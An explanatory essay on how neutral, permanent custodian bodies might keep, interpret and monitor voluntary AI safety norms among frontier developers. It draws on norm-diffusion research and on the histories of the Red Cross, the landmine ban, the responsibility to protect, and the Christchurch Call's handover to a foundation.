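# Neutral standing custodians for AI safety norms and transnational advocacy networks

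## What is a neutral standing custodian of a norm?

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe, published ten principles for artificial intelligence. The Associated Press reported that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were present. One principle is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". A reader may fairly ask who will check in 2031 whether that principle is being followed.

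A custodian of a norm is a body that keeps the norm's text, convenes the parties to it, interprets it and reports on whether they comply with it. The custodian is standing if it has its own staff, budget and legal existence, so that it continues between meetings and after its founders leave. It is neutral if it takes no side among the parties and they believe that it takes none. Much of the vocabulary for discussing such bodies comes from political science, particularly two 1998 works, one on how norms spread and one on the campaigns that spread them.

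### How a norm spreads

A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor should behave, whether or not it is law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the definition that most scholars accept, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". They stress that a norm differs from other rules by its "oughtness", so people disapprove of those who break it. Researchers can detect a norm even when some actors break it, because those actors tend to justify themselves. The United States, for example, explained why it felt compelled to go on using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines.

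Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, though many norms never reach the third. In the first, emergence, a few people with strong views about proper conduct, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others. They draw attention to a problem, often by giving it a new name, and have to argue against older norms. Campaigners for women's suffrage, for example, faced settled ideas about what women's interests were. If norm entrepreneurs win over enough states, the norm passes a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. More states then adopt the norm quickly, often without domestic pressure. Governments do this partly to look legitimate, partly to conform, and partly because their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and hardly discuss it, as few now discuss whether medical staff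 should have immunity in war.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, though they concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it. Women's suffrage took from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 until 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed, and some forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel mines spread far faster. Sixty states, again about a third, supported it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the Ottawa treaty that December.

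Which states adopt the norm also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain, which produced mines, were critical to the ban, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. Critical states need not all agree, since the United States stayed out of the treaty and the cascade still happened.

The idea of critical parties applies to AI much better than the one-third figure, which probably means little when the parties are companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), so a third of them might be two firms. Nearly every one is critical, because a safety limit that one leading developer ignores may protect nobody.

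Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norm entrepreneurs need an organisation as a platform before a norm reaches its tipping point. This may be a group they set up for the purpose or an existing international organisation with other business. In most cases, the norm must also become part of specific international rules and organisations before it can reach that point. The rules define the norm and what counts as breaking it, and they give states a procedure for coordinating their disapproval. After the Gulf War, for instance, established norms on chemical and biological weapons allowed governments to coordinate sanctions on Iraq and an intrusive system of inspections.

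A norm does not always need a custodian. Women's suffrage cascaded without one, and it spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had a regional commission on women from 1928, as in regions that had none. But suffrage is unusually easy to observe, since a country's election law is public and either lets women vote or does not. The case for a custodian is much stronger when compliance is hard to observe, as with AI testing, where outsiders mostly cannot see whether a company tested a model properly before selling it.

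### The networks that do the spreading

Norm entrepreneurs seldom work alone. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called groups and individuals in several countries who exchange information and work together for a shared cause "transnational advocacy networks". A rapporteur's account of a talk by Sikkink (Carnegie, 2000) described the members as non-state actors "bound together by shared values". These values distinguish a network from a business alliance, whose members may share only a desire for profit.

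Keck and Sikkink's best-known idea is the boomerang, in which a demand leaves a country and comes back with more force. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes how local activists whose demands are blocked, often by their own government, turn to international non-governmental organisations. These organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever is blocking the change.

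*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international organisations start themselves when a policy is blocked at the international level. In the ordinary boomerang, international groups answer a request from local people and owe something to them. Specialists who start a campaign without such a request have a weaker claim to represent anyone. Campaigns on advanced AI seem likely to start this way more often than campaigns on issues such as land rights, because so much of the concern about AI began among researchers.

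Advocates can also apply this pressure without going through a government. Finnemore and Sikkink note that environmental activists went directly to McDonald's in their campaign against its clamshell sandwich containers. That precedent is closer to AI than most of the human-rights cases.

According to The Society Pages, Keck and Sikkink's networks draw their power from information, symbols, leverage and accountability.

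- **Information.** The network gathers facts that the responsible party would not volunteer and gets them quickly to journalists and officials who can use them.
- **Symbols.** Campaigners choose an image or event that makes a distant problem vivid. Graphic pictures of injuries did this for the mine ban.
- **Leverage.** A weak group borrows the strength of a powerful one, such as a government that can withhold aid or customers who can stop buying.
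- **Accountability.** The network holds an actor to its own earlier words and publicises the gap between promise and conduct.

A campaign can hold a company accountable by quoting its written promises back at it, but this tactic loses much of its force if the company can revise a promise whenever it becomes awkward. A campaign therefore has a practical need for a custodian that keeps the text fixed, even though campaigns and custodians are very different bodies.

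These tactics suit some causes better than others. Keck and Sikkink argued that norms spread best across cultures when they concern legal equality of opportunity, or bodily harm to vulnerable people with a short chain of cause and effect. Finnemore and Sikkink use this argument to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for suffrage succeeded while the temperance campaign, which involved many of the same people, failed. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, disagrees, arguing that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that nobody has banned. If Keck and Sikkink are right, AI safety is an awkward fit for these tactics, because although the feared harm is bodily, the chain from a training decision inside a company to an injured person is long, and experts dispute several of its links. AI safety advocates cannot count on the public revulsion that drove the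 mine ban, so they may have to rely more on institutions.

### The five tasks of a custodian

To illustrate a custodian's tasks, suppose frontier developers agree to let outside assessors test each new model before releasing it.

Somebody has to hold the authoritative wording of the norm, record amendments and say how the parties can make new ones. *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* (Romaniuk and Grice, 2018) quotes the political scientist Gregory Raymond's observation that all norms vary over time in their shared meaning and in how far people conform to them. Without a shared text, five companies that each publish their own version of the testing promise will be making five different promises after a few years.

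**Convening.** The parties need to meet regularly to deal with new problems and revise the text. Meetings may also build trust. Finnemore and Sikkink recall an older theory of European integration, which held that people who often work together on technical tasks come to trust one another by habit.

**Interpreting.** The imaginary norm does not specify whether "release" includes giving the model to fifty chosen customers or using it inside the company to write software. Each developer will prefer the reading that suits its own schedule. A custodian decides on one reading for everyone and publishes it as a precedent for later cases.

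**Monitoring.** The custodian collects information about what the parties do and reports on it. It may rely on the parties' own returns, ask for documents or send people to look, and the value of the report depends heavily on which method it uses. Finnemore and Sikkink's model is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which after the first Geneva Convention became the convention's "chief socializing agent" and publicised violations. In a 2018 volume from Dejusticia, a Colombian research and advocacy organisation, Sikkink describes what she calls the information paradox, in which effective work on information can lead people to think that advocacy is failing. If a custodian finds more breaches each year, the norm may be decaying or the custodian may simply be getting better at finding them, and it has to be able to tell the public which.

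**Deciding who is in good standing.** Finally, someone decides which companies may still claim to be parties to the norm. Inis Claude, a scholar of the United Nations, called international organisations "custodians of the seals of international approval and disapproval", which closely describes this task. If governments follow norms for legitimacy and esteem, and companies do so for similar reasons, then approval has to be something they can lose, because customers and ministers learn nothing from a list that no company is ever removed from.

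The later tasks above generally depend on the earlier ones. No one can fairly strike a company off without evidence of a breach, and no one can show a breach without an agreed text and an agreed reading of it. Many existing bodies do the early tasks but not the later ones, which cause more trouble with the parties.

The people who do this work also change the norm they look after. Finnemore and Sikkink cite studies finding that economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits, and so could not defend the projects as good economics. A custodian of AI safety norms staffed by security engineers would probably interpret "safe" differently from one staffed by lawyers, even if both acted in good faith.

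### Bodies that resemble a custodian

Several other kinds of organisation do some of this work, and people often describe them in similar language.

| Body | For whom it acts | What it does with a norm | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | All the parties to the norm | Carries out the five tasks indefinitely | Report it and withdraw good standing |
| Convener | Those who accept the invitation | Brings parties together, with no continuing duty | Little, beyond not inviting the party again |
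| Campaign | A cause | Argues for the norm and presses those who resist | Publicise it and call on stronger allies |
| Trade association | Its member companies | Defends their common interests, sometimes with a code of conduct | Expel the member, if its rules allow |
| Regulator | The public, under a statute | Makes or applies binding rules | Impose legal penalties |

The distinction between convener and custodian is the easiest to miss because both are present at the launch. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, quotes Ditchley's director crediting the king's "unique convening power" for the gathering behind the Dumfries House Principles, the ten principles that opened this section. That power can bring rivals together, but it does not by itself make anyone responsible for reading their test results three years later.

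A trade association is harder to distinguish from a custodian, since it may have permanent staff, a written code and even a complaints procedure. The distinction depends on whom it serves when a member's interest conflicts with the norm. Some industries have also set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body, usually funded by the industry, that sets and enforces rules for its members. Such an organisation can perform all five tasks, but neither this nor its name shows whether it is neutral.

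Unlike a regulator, a custodian has no power to compel. It may look after a norm that is also law, as the Red Cross does, but it relies on the parties' consent to gain access and on other people's reactions to have any effect. This is a weakness, but it also means that companies whose governments are hostile to each other can, at least in principle, belong to the same arrangement, which no national regulator can offer them.

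The main difficulty is that a custodian must be acceptable to all sides, while a campaign takes one. Finnemore and Sikkink note that norm entrepreneurs may have to behave badly by the standards of the day in order to change those standards, as suffragettes did when they broke windows, refused to pay taxes and chained themselves to fences. The same conduct would ruin a custodian that needs a company's confidential test results, because the company will share them only if it expects fair treatment.

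A custodian can support a norm and still be neutral among the parties to it. The custodian of a ban on mines, for example, may be wholly against mines, so long as it treats every signatory alike. Even equal treatment is hard to achieve among competing firms, because the same rule rarely affects them all equally. A requirement to wait for outside tests hurts a developer about to release a model much more than one a year behind, and the first will be tempted to see a strict reading as a favour to the second. The custodian can avoid this accusation by reading the rule loosely, but then the campaigners who fought for the norm will have reason to say that it has changed sides.

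## Do norms and campaigns outlive the people who started them?

Finnemore and Sikkink's account of a norm's life cycle ends when people take the norm for granted. By then many of its first advocates have died or moved on, and others have to maintain it. Organisations often outlive their founders, in one case by more than a century, but an organisation's survival does not mean that anyone still obeys the norm it promotes.

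### The Red Cross after Dunant

Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman, saw the aftermath of the Battle of Solferino in 1859 and wrote a memoir that ended with a plea for neutral societies to help the wounded on both sides. In February 1863 he and four other Genevans formed the committee that became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *Governing Armed Conflicts* (2021) recounts that the committee invited governments to a conference that year. At a second conference in 1864, sixteen states adopted the committee's draft of the first Geneva Convention without major changes.

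The committee lost Dunant, its best-known advocate, early but kept the same president for forty-six years. Dunant's business collapsed in 1867, he went bankrupt, and the committee made him leave. He lived in poverty and obscurity for many years before he shared the first Nobel Peace Prize in 1901. Gustave Moynier, a lawyer and another of the five founders, became president in 1864 and held the post until he died in 1910.

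Palmieri (2013), in *An institution standing the test of time?*, tries to explain why the committee survived. He is the ICRC's historical research officer but wrote the article in a personal capacity. He notes that the founders intended the committee to be permanent from their first meeting, and that they rarely disagreed on fundamentals because they came from the same city, class and religion. Their experience also differed in useful ways, since they included a lawyer, a general, two surgeons and a tireless publicist, Dunant. Palmieri allows for luck too, because the committee happened to arise in a neutral country.

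Members of the International Committee of the Red Cross chose their own successors, so no government could vote them out. They chose only fellow Swiss, and at first only Genevans. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the committee favoured admitting members from the national Red Cross societies. It changed its mind when the war spread nationalism to those societies, and it defended its Swiss character from then on. A committee with French and German members might well have split. Russia's government proposed an international membership in 1884, 1887 and 1897, and the other participants at the Red Cross conferences declined each time. Russia had also tried in 1874 to fold the Geneva Convention into a much broader code on the conduct of war, but the committee defeated the proposal with the Swiss government's help.

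The committee was also very cheap to run. According to Palmieri, it grew from five members to only nine in its first fifty years, paid most of its own costs, and did little except write letters and discuss relief in theory. It could survive long quiet periods that would have closed an organisation with salaries to pay.

The First World War gave governments on both sides a practical reason to want the committee, since it could tell them what had happened to their captured soldiers. By the end of 1914 some 1,200 people, mostly volunteers, were working for its agency for prisoners of war. During the war and its aftermath, about forty delegates made 524 visits to prison camps.

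The committee's most serious rival appeared just after the war. Henry Davison of the American Red Cross, with President Wilson's support, set up a League of Red Cross Societies drawn from the winning side. The League was to focus on peacetime health, on the theory that there would be no more wars, and the committee would have become what *Governing Armed Conflicts* calls a "museum piece". The committee survived because wars continued, because the American plan won less support than its planners expected, and because the committee's small Genevan membership stayed united. The League also survived and is now the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies.

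The treaty mandate often credited for the ICRC's long life protects it well today but cannot explain how it survived its early decades. The ICRC is legally a private Swiss association, but the Geneva Conventions of 1949 give it specific tasks, including visits to prisoners of war. A government that wanted to replace it would have to persuade nearly every other state to amend them. The 1864 Convention did not mention the ICRC, which received its mandate only after it had made itself useful.

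### What it cost to last

In October 1942 the committee considered a draft public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war. By then its members knew a good deal about the deportation and murder of Jews. The cautious draft named neither the victims nor Germany, and most members had been inclined to issue it. Philipp Etter, a committee member and the president of Switzerland that year, argued against it, as did some senior colleagues, and the committee dropped it. They expected that an appeal would achieve nothing and might end the ICRC's access to prisoners of war. Silence was also easier legally because states had not yet adopted the ICRC's proposals for protecting civilians in enemy hands. The ICRC has since acknowledged that its response to the Holocaust was a failure.

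No one can know whether an appeal would have saved anyone. But some of the features that had preserved the committee in 1919 seem to have worked against it in 1942. It was small, cohesive and close to the Swiss government, which was then surrounded by the Axis powers and anxious not to provoke them. Its members also risked losing the prison visits that had made the ICRC indispensable. A custodian of AI safety norms that depended on developers for access to their models would be similarly tempted to stay silent, though with far less at stake, whenever it found something a developer wanted kept quiet.

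The other cost is financial. The ICRC first forecast a 2024 budget of 2.1 billion Swiss francs, 13% below its revised 2023 budget. For 2026 it approved 1.8 billion, 17% less than in 2025, and blamed falling donor contributions. Swissinfo's *ICRC forced to cut 2,900 full-time positions worldwide* reported that the job cuts would affect about 200 people at headquarters. In September 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) that she expected a stable budget that year but no growth in the foreseeable future.

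A treaty mandate does not guarantee an income. Most of the ICRC's money pays for relief in war zones, and a body that only kept a text and reported on compliance would need a small fraction of it. But *Governing Armed Conflicts* counts the move into field operations among the reasons for the ICRC's resilience, so a cheaper ICRC without them might not have lasted.

### What campaigns do after they win

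The ICRC began as a small committee that was meant to last. Most campaigns have a specific goal, such as a treaty, and must decide what to do next if they achieve it. Haddad (2013) points out in *After the Norm Cascade* that scholars had mostly ignored this decision because they assumed that campaigners matter most while a norm is emerging and that officials take over later.

Haddad explains that organisation theory predicts three outcomes for an organisation that has served its purpose. It may disband, because its founders created it as a tool for that purpose. Out2Play, a charity that built playgrounds at public primary schools in New York City, closed for this reason. It may instead take its skills to another cause, which takes fewer resources than building a new organisation. The March of Dimes raised money to fight polio, then turned to birth defects after Jonas Salk's vaccine. Finally,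 the organisation may expand its mission around the original cause by doing more of the same work or adding related activities.

Haddad studied the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a large alliance of local and international non-governmental organisations that had campaigned for the Rome Statute. This 1998 treaty created a permanent court for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. After the treaty came into force in 2002, the coalition kept working on the same cause. It expanded its advocacy and began to provide services on behalf of the new court.

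The most likely reason the coalition continued is that the treaty's entry into force completed only part of its job, whereas a campaign for a playground is finished once the playground opens. Many states, including several of the most powerful, had not joined the treaty. The court has no police force and relies on governments to arrest suspects, so it needed allies who would press those governments to cooperate. The coalition already had members and contacts in many countries, and building the same network itself would have been slow and expensive for the court.

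This kind of expansion helps a norm, but it does not produce a neutral custodian. A coalition that provides services for a court has strong reasons to want the court to succeed, so it may hesitate to publicise the court's mistakes. A campaign for independent testing of AI models could be in the same position if its staff later helped run the testing body. They would bring knowledge and commitment, but someone else would have to judge whether the tests were any good.

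### The mine ban and its first withdrawals

Haddad cites the International Campaign to Ban Landmines as a campaign that moved to a new cause, because it later took up cluster bombs, but it also continued to work on landmines. Six non-governmental organisations launched the campaign in 1992, and it shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, a few weeks before governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. Williams stepped down as coordinator soon afterwards. The campaign then set up Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers who report each year on whether states are complying with the ban.

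Under the treaty, governments must report on their own stockpiles and clearance work. They can in principle send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but they have been very reluctant to do so. A small support unit in Geneva helps with meetings and paperwork. Most of the independent monitoring therefore falls to the campaigners, who published their twenty-eighth annual report in November 2026.

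That report described the hardest year in the treaty's history. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), the treaty now covers 162 states, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have become the first to withdraw. They announced their decisions in 2025, citing the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). All five lie on or near Russia's border. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and its officials have said it might export some to allies. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

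Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. This figure is imperfect evidence about the treaty because it includes casualties from other explosive remnants of war, and about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined. Withdrawals from the treaty cannot have caused many of them, since the countries that left were only beginning to rearm.

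The Monitor's researchers documented the withdrawals and traced the orders for new mines, so that nobody could rearm unnoticed. Under the treaty, a state that is at war when its notice period expires remains bound until the war ends, so Ukraine could not leave quickly. It claimed instead to have suspended the treaty. The Monitor called this unlawful and reported that Ukraine was producing and using mines, including some dropped by drones. The campaign kept recruiting states, and its director pointed out that Lebanon had joined during a conflict.

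Neither the campaign nor the support unit could stop the five governments from leaving. The treaty allows any state to withdraw on six months' notice if it explains its reasons, and they followed this procedure. The campaign also had nothing to offer Finland or Poland in place of the mines. Those governments believed a country outside the treaty might invade, and a monitoring body cannot supply soldiers or a security guarantee. The campaign could argue, as it had in the 1990s, that mines have little military value and harm civilians for decades, but these governments judged the threat differently.

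Five states out of more than 160 is a small share, but the damage is greater than that suggests. Many members of the treaty have no hostile neighbour and give up little by keeping the ban. The states on Russia's border are among those for which keeping it was a large sacrifice, and they left when that sacrifice grew. Rules between AI developers could fail in the same way. A company that is comfortably ahead can wait for outside tests, but if it believes that a rival outside the arrangement is about to overtake it, waiting will start to look dangerous whatever the custodian reports.

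The ban has influenced states that never accepted it. Bloomfield (2015) notes in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* that the United States, China, Russia and India all opposed the treaty but largely conformed to it, especially by not selling mines. That restraint has weakened. The Monitor reports that Russia has used mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* relays the Monitor's finding that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026, after the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmines. If Poland exports mines, it will revive a trade that even the treaty's opponents had mostly given up.

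### A commission that closed

The responsibility to protect is the principle that each state must protect its people from mass atrocities and that other states should act if it fails, by force as a last resort. It came from the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, a group of twelve that worked for little more than a year. The commission had no permanent body to carry the idea forward.

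Madokoro (2019), in *International commissions as norm entrepreneurs*, traces how the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty arrived at the idea of a "responsibility to protect". Mass killings in Rwanda and Srebrenica, followed by NATO's campaign in Kosovo without UN authorisation, had left governments divided between protecting people and respecting sovereignty. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, asked them to resolve the dilemma. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, offered to set up a commission, and Annan supported the offer but doubted that the commission would work under the UN. An Australian and an Algerian co-chaired it, to represent North and South. The commission held five full meetings and eleven regional and national consultations in cities from Santiago to Beijing.

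The commissioners decided early that they needed a new phrase. Their model was "sustainable development", which an earlier commission had used to reconcile environmentalists and supporters of economic growth. They avoided "humanitarian intervention" because aid organisations such as the ICRC did not want the word "humanitarian" attached to military operations, and because many developing countries associated the phrase with colonial rule. Instead, they borrowed from Francis Deng, a UN official who had argued that sovereignty brings responsibilities. This allowed them to present protection as part of sovereignty.

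A temporary commission has advantages. Madokoro observes that the sponsors handle funding and staffing, so the members can concentrate on the problem, although the result may then reflect the sponsors' views. The members also have no organisation to preserve and can risk offending people. But the commission closes once it has reported, and its ideas then depend on others taking them up.

Gareth Evans, the Australian co-chair of the commission that proposed the responsibility to protect, also sat on a UN panel that endorsed the idea in 2004. The world's governments accepted a version of it at the 2005 UN summit. Advocates later founded the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect in New York, which works with a group of sympathetic governments to get the principle into UN documents. The principle stayed on the agenda because a fairly small circle of advocates, officials and scholars,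 some of them former commissioners, kept putting it there.

The custodians of the "responsibility to protect" could not keep its content fixed. The commission that proposed the principle had suggested criteria for deciding when force is justified and had left open what should happen if the Security Council failed to act. Governments at the 2005 summit dropped the criteria and insisted that the Council authorise any use of force. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's campaign ended with the fall of Muammar Gaddafi. Russia, China and others complained that NATO had gone far beyond its mandate, while NATO governments said that they could not have protected Libyans otherwise. No custodian had the authority to decide which interpretation was correct. The dispute made agreement on Syria harder, and the principle did little for the Rohingya in Myanmar.

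People at the UN still use the phrase, so in one sense the commission's idea has outlived the commission by a quarter of a century. The case suggests that a temporary body can launch a norm very effectively if well-placed people are willing to continue its work, but that it cannot settle later arguments about what the norm means.

### How a norm goes backwards

Scholars of norms were slow to study such reversals. In a 2009 article on the United States and torture, Ryder McKeown accused his field of a "nice norm bias" because it neglected the possibility that even a fully accepted norm could be undone, a process he called norm regress. His example was the interrogation of prisoners after 11 September 2001. The Bush administration argued that some harsh methods were permissible, rather than simply breaking the rule against torture in secret, and so moved the subject from humanitarian law to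 national security. McKeown compared this with the landmine campaign, which had moved an issue in the opposite direction. He thought the norm against torture had lost much of its legitimacy inside the United States and that further torture by liberal states could undermine it internationally.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, reviewed the article on the blog Duck of Minerva and was not fully convinced. McKeown relied heavily on the apathy of the American public. Carpenter thought other countries' reactions were a better measure, and McKeown had little evidence about those. She also asked why a violation by a respected state should discredit the norm rather than the state. But she accepted that claiming a rule no longer applies is different from breaking it and denying having done so. She wondered whether activists who pressed the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing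 terror suspects might defeat their own purpose by prompting it to openly claim a right it had so far left vague.

That possibility is awkward for a custodian, because interpreting a norm involves asking such questions. If a custodian asks an AI developer whether its testing promise covers models it uses only internally, the developer may answer no, and the norm will then be officially narrower than before. Never asking is probably worse in most cases, since each company then interprets the norm for itself, but McKeown's argument is a reason to choose carefully when to ask.

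The withdrawals from the mine ban only partly fit his description. The five governments said openly that the ban no longer suited them, which on his argument should damage it more than secret use would. But they gave notice and explained themselves, and so treated the treaty as binding until they had left. Whether this is regress or a limited exception will depend largely on whether countries far from Russia also withdraw.

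Bloomfield calls those who defend an existing norm against change "norm antipreneurs". He argues that they have large advantages when the norm is well entrenched, and that scholars have underrated these advantages. Reformers generally have to win over many governments, while antipreneurs may need only a veto or a long delay. Bloomfield adds two roles, the "competitor entrepreneur" and the "creative resister", because many actors do more than promote or block a change.

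Once a norm against mines or torture is established, its supporters become antipreneurs too and gain the advantages of defending the status quo. The Mine Ban Treaty's supporters, for example, can rely on a text that allows no reservations and is hard to amend. Advocates of AI safety norms do not yet have these advantages. At present developers mostly decide for themselves how to test and release their models, so people who want to keep that arrangement have the advantage.

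### Survival of the body and survival of the norm

An organisation can last while its norm changes almost completely, so its survival doesn't show that the norm survived. Governments created the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to conserve whale stocks so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. In 1982 its members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Bloomfield suggests that the opponents of whaling won partly because they were more powerful than the whaling states, most of which were small. The commission still meets under its original convention, but Japan, which wanted to hunt commercially, left it in 2019.

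The Red Cross has a different problem, because obedience to the norms it looks after has clearly not kept pace with its growth. In September 2026, the ICRC's *We can adapt to anything, but not to war* described "egregious violations" of humanitarian law and conflicts without end. *Governing Armed Conflicts* likewise reports that combatants frequently break even the most basic rules, although the arrangement for looking after those rules has hardly changed since the 1860s. The norm against bombing hospitals still has some force, since governments accused of breaking it tend to deny the attack or claim that fighters were inside. A custodian can easily count its members, staff and meetings, so it may be tempted to report these as achievements when compliance is poor or unknown.

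Cases like these can also mislead, since researchers write about the ICRC because it survived. Palmieri notes that its founders chose the most common form of private association in Europe and North America at the time, and few people now study the many associations of that kind that disappeared. Suppose that fifty of them let members choose their successors and only one lasted. A historian who studied only the survivor might credit its success to that rule, although the forty-nine failures had the same rule. Bloomfield similarly says that research on norms suffers from "case selection bias" because scholars have concentrated on those who promote new norms.

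The responsibility to protect is also a poor basis for estimating how often temporary commissions succeed. Madokoro lists several other such commissions, including the Commission on Global Governance of 1992 and the Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons of 1995. They too had eminent members and government sponsors, but few people outside the field could now name anything they proposed.

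A partial remedy is to study the times when a famous survivor nearly failed, to see what threatened it and who helped. In 1874 the ICRC needed the Swiss government to help defend the Geneva Convention, and in 1919 it needed its members to stay united against a richer rival. The founders of an AI custodian can learn more from these episodes than from the ICRC's age, because the episodes show specific kinds of help that a new body might need and may not have.

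## How do founders hand a norm over to a permanent body?

The founders of the Red Cross meant their committee to be permanent from the first meeting, so they never had to pass their norm to anyone else. Founders who also run a country or a company usually need to set up a separate body and transfer the work to it. Governments and technology companies have done this several times since 2016, giving up very different amounts of control.

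### The steps of a handover

Suppose the developers in the earlier example of outside testing have run their agreement themselves for two years and now want a new body to take it over. The new body will need the agreement's name, because a founder who keeps it could later attach it to a weaker promise. It will also need the text, which is easy to transfer, and the records of how the founders settled earlier disputes about its meaning, which are just as important. Data is harder to transfer because the founders will probably need a developer's consent to pass on test results it supplied in confidence. Contracts with laboratories often require consent too. Founders generally transfer working relationships by moving the people involved to the new body, since no legal document can transfer them.

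The founders then have to decide who may amend the text. If they can still change it on their own, they haven't really handed it over, but if the new board can change it alone, a few directors could quickly weaken it. One solution is to make most rules fairly easy to change and a few central ones very hard.

Founders nearly always choose the first board, because a new body has no members to elect one. The rule for replacing those directors matters more in the long run. Directors may choose their own successors, members may elect them, or outside organisations may appoint them.

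Many founders also keep seats on the board, and some keep a veto. They have good reasons, since they know the subject and other companies may join because they are there. But a founder with a permanent seat can obstruct a ruling against itself as easily in its tenth year as in its first. The simplest safeguard is to set a date when the seats expire.

Finally, the founding documents should specify who receives the name, text and data if the body closes, and who can take the work away if the body does it badly. Founders are probably tempted to skip this at launch, when people are praising the new body.

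### The Christchurch Call

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He broadcast the attack live for 17 minutes (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, 2024). Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a summit in Paris where governments and technology companies adopted the Christchurch Call, a set of 25 voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online.

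The Christchurch Call's secretariat began as a unit in the New Zealand prime minister's department, so its future depended on whoever held that office. Jacinda Ardern resigned as prime minister in January 2023 and became the Call's unpaid special envoy that April. Her party lost power later that year. In November the Call's leaders agreed that New Zealand and France should build a more resilient secretariat. In May 2024, *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* announced the result, a Wellington charity called the Christchurch Call Foundation. Luxon was by then New Zealand's prime minister, and his government stopped funding the Call on 30 June. The foundation's secretariat took over the next day.

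The foundation took on the support work and most of the relationships. Paul Ash, who had led the secretariat from the beginning according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Paul Ash*, became the foundation's first chief executive. Ardern became patron, another unpaid role, and continues to talk to leaders and promote the Call.

Under the joint statement, leaders from all sectors still make the key decisions about the Call's direction. The two governments did not give the foundation that authority. This protects the commitments from a board that the Call's members did not elect, but it may also make them hard to update. In 2024 the Call had 56 governments and 19 online service providers, as well as more than 50 civil society groups, and they would presumably have to agree on any serious change.

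The choice of the first board is much less transparent. The Charities Register's *Charity Summary* classifies the foundation as a charitable trust and restricts access to its officers' names. Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed by Its Multistakeholder Community* argued that the Call's participants should govern the foundation, and compared it with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. Both bodies moved away from a government, but ICANN's participants gained legal powers over its board. Luxon and Macron announced no similar powers for the Call's participants, who could object to a poor decision by the foundation but would have no clear way to reverse it.

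The new body began with enough money to operate, receiving about 3.7 million New Zealand dollars in the year to March 2025 and spending about 2.3 million. Private foundations helped with the launch, though Carnegie Corporation's grant lasted only twelve months. Tech Policy Press's *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* welcomed the end of government money but warned that the Call would fade unless Ardern built legitimacy and consensus. If so, the handover was only partly complete, because the new body still relied on its founder's personal standing.

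The foundation has not faded so far. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026) pointed to its protocol for coordinating governments and companies when a terrorist attack has an online component. He also promised that a benchmark of how AI systems respond to potentially harmful conversations would follow within weeks. But he worried that similar forums were struggling to keep their participants, partly because attention and money had moved to AI. This is a chief executive's account of his own organisation, so it is good evidence that the foundation is active but much weaker evidence that platforms keep the 25 commitments.

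The Call's norm has some protection if the foundation closes, because other organisations now have their own reasons to maintain parts of it. A UNESCO official told Lynch, in *Questions loom over Christchurch Call’s future as new foundation launches*, that the Call's demand for transparency from technology companies had become central to policies elsewhere, and that UNESCO had drawn on the Call for its own guidelines on digital platforms.

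### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017 as a joint project. Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. A company that finds such an image or video can add its hash, and other companies can then search for copies without exchanging the file itself.

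The Christchurch attack led the companies to turn this project into a separate organisation. In September 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, a Facebook executive who chaired the forum, presented the plan at a Christchurch Call event alongside the UN General Assembly. *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders’ Week*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), described a fully staffed legal entity with a wider remit that included violent extremism. The ministry credits the Call with driving the reform.

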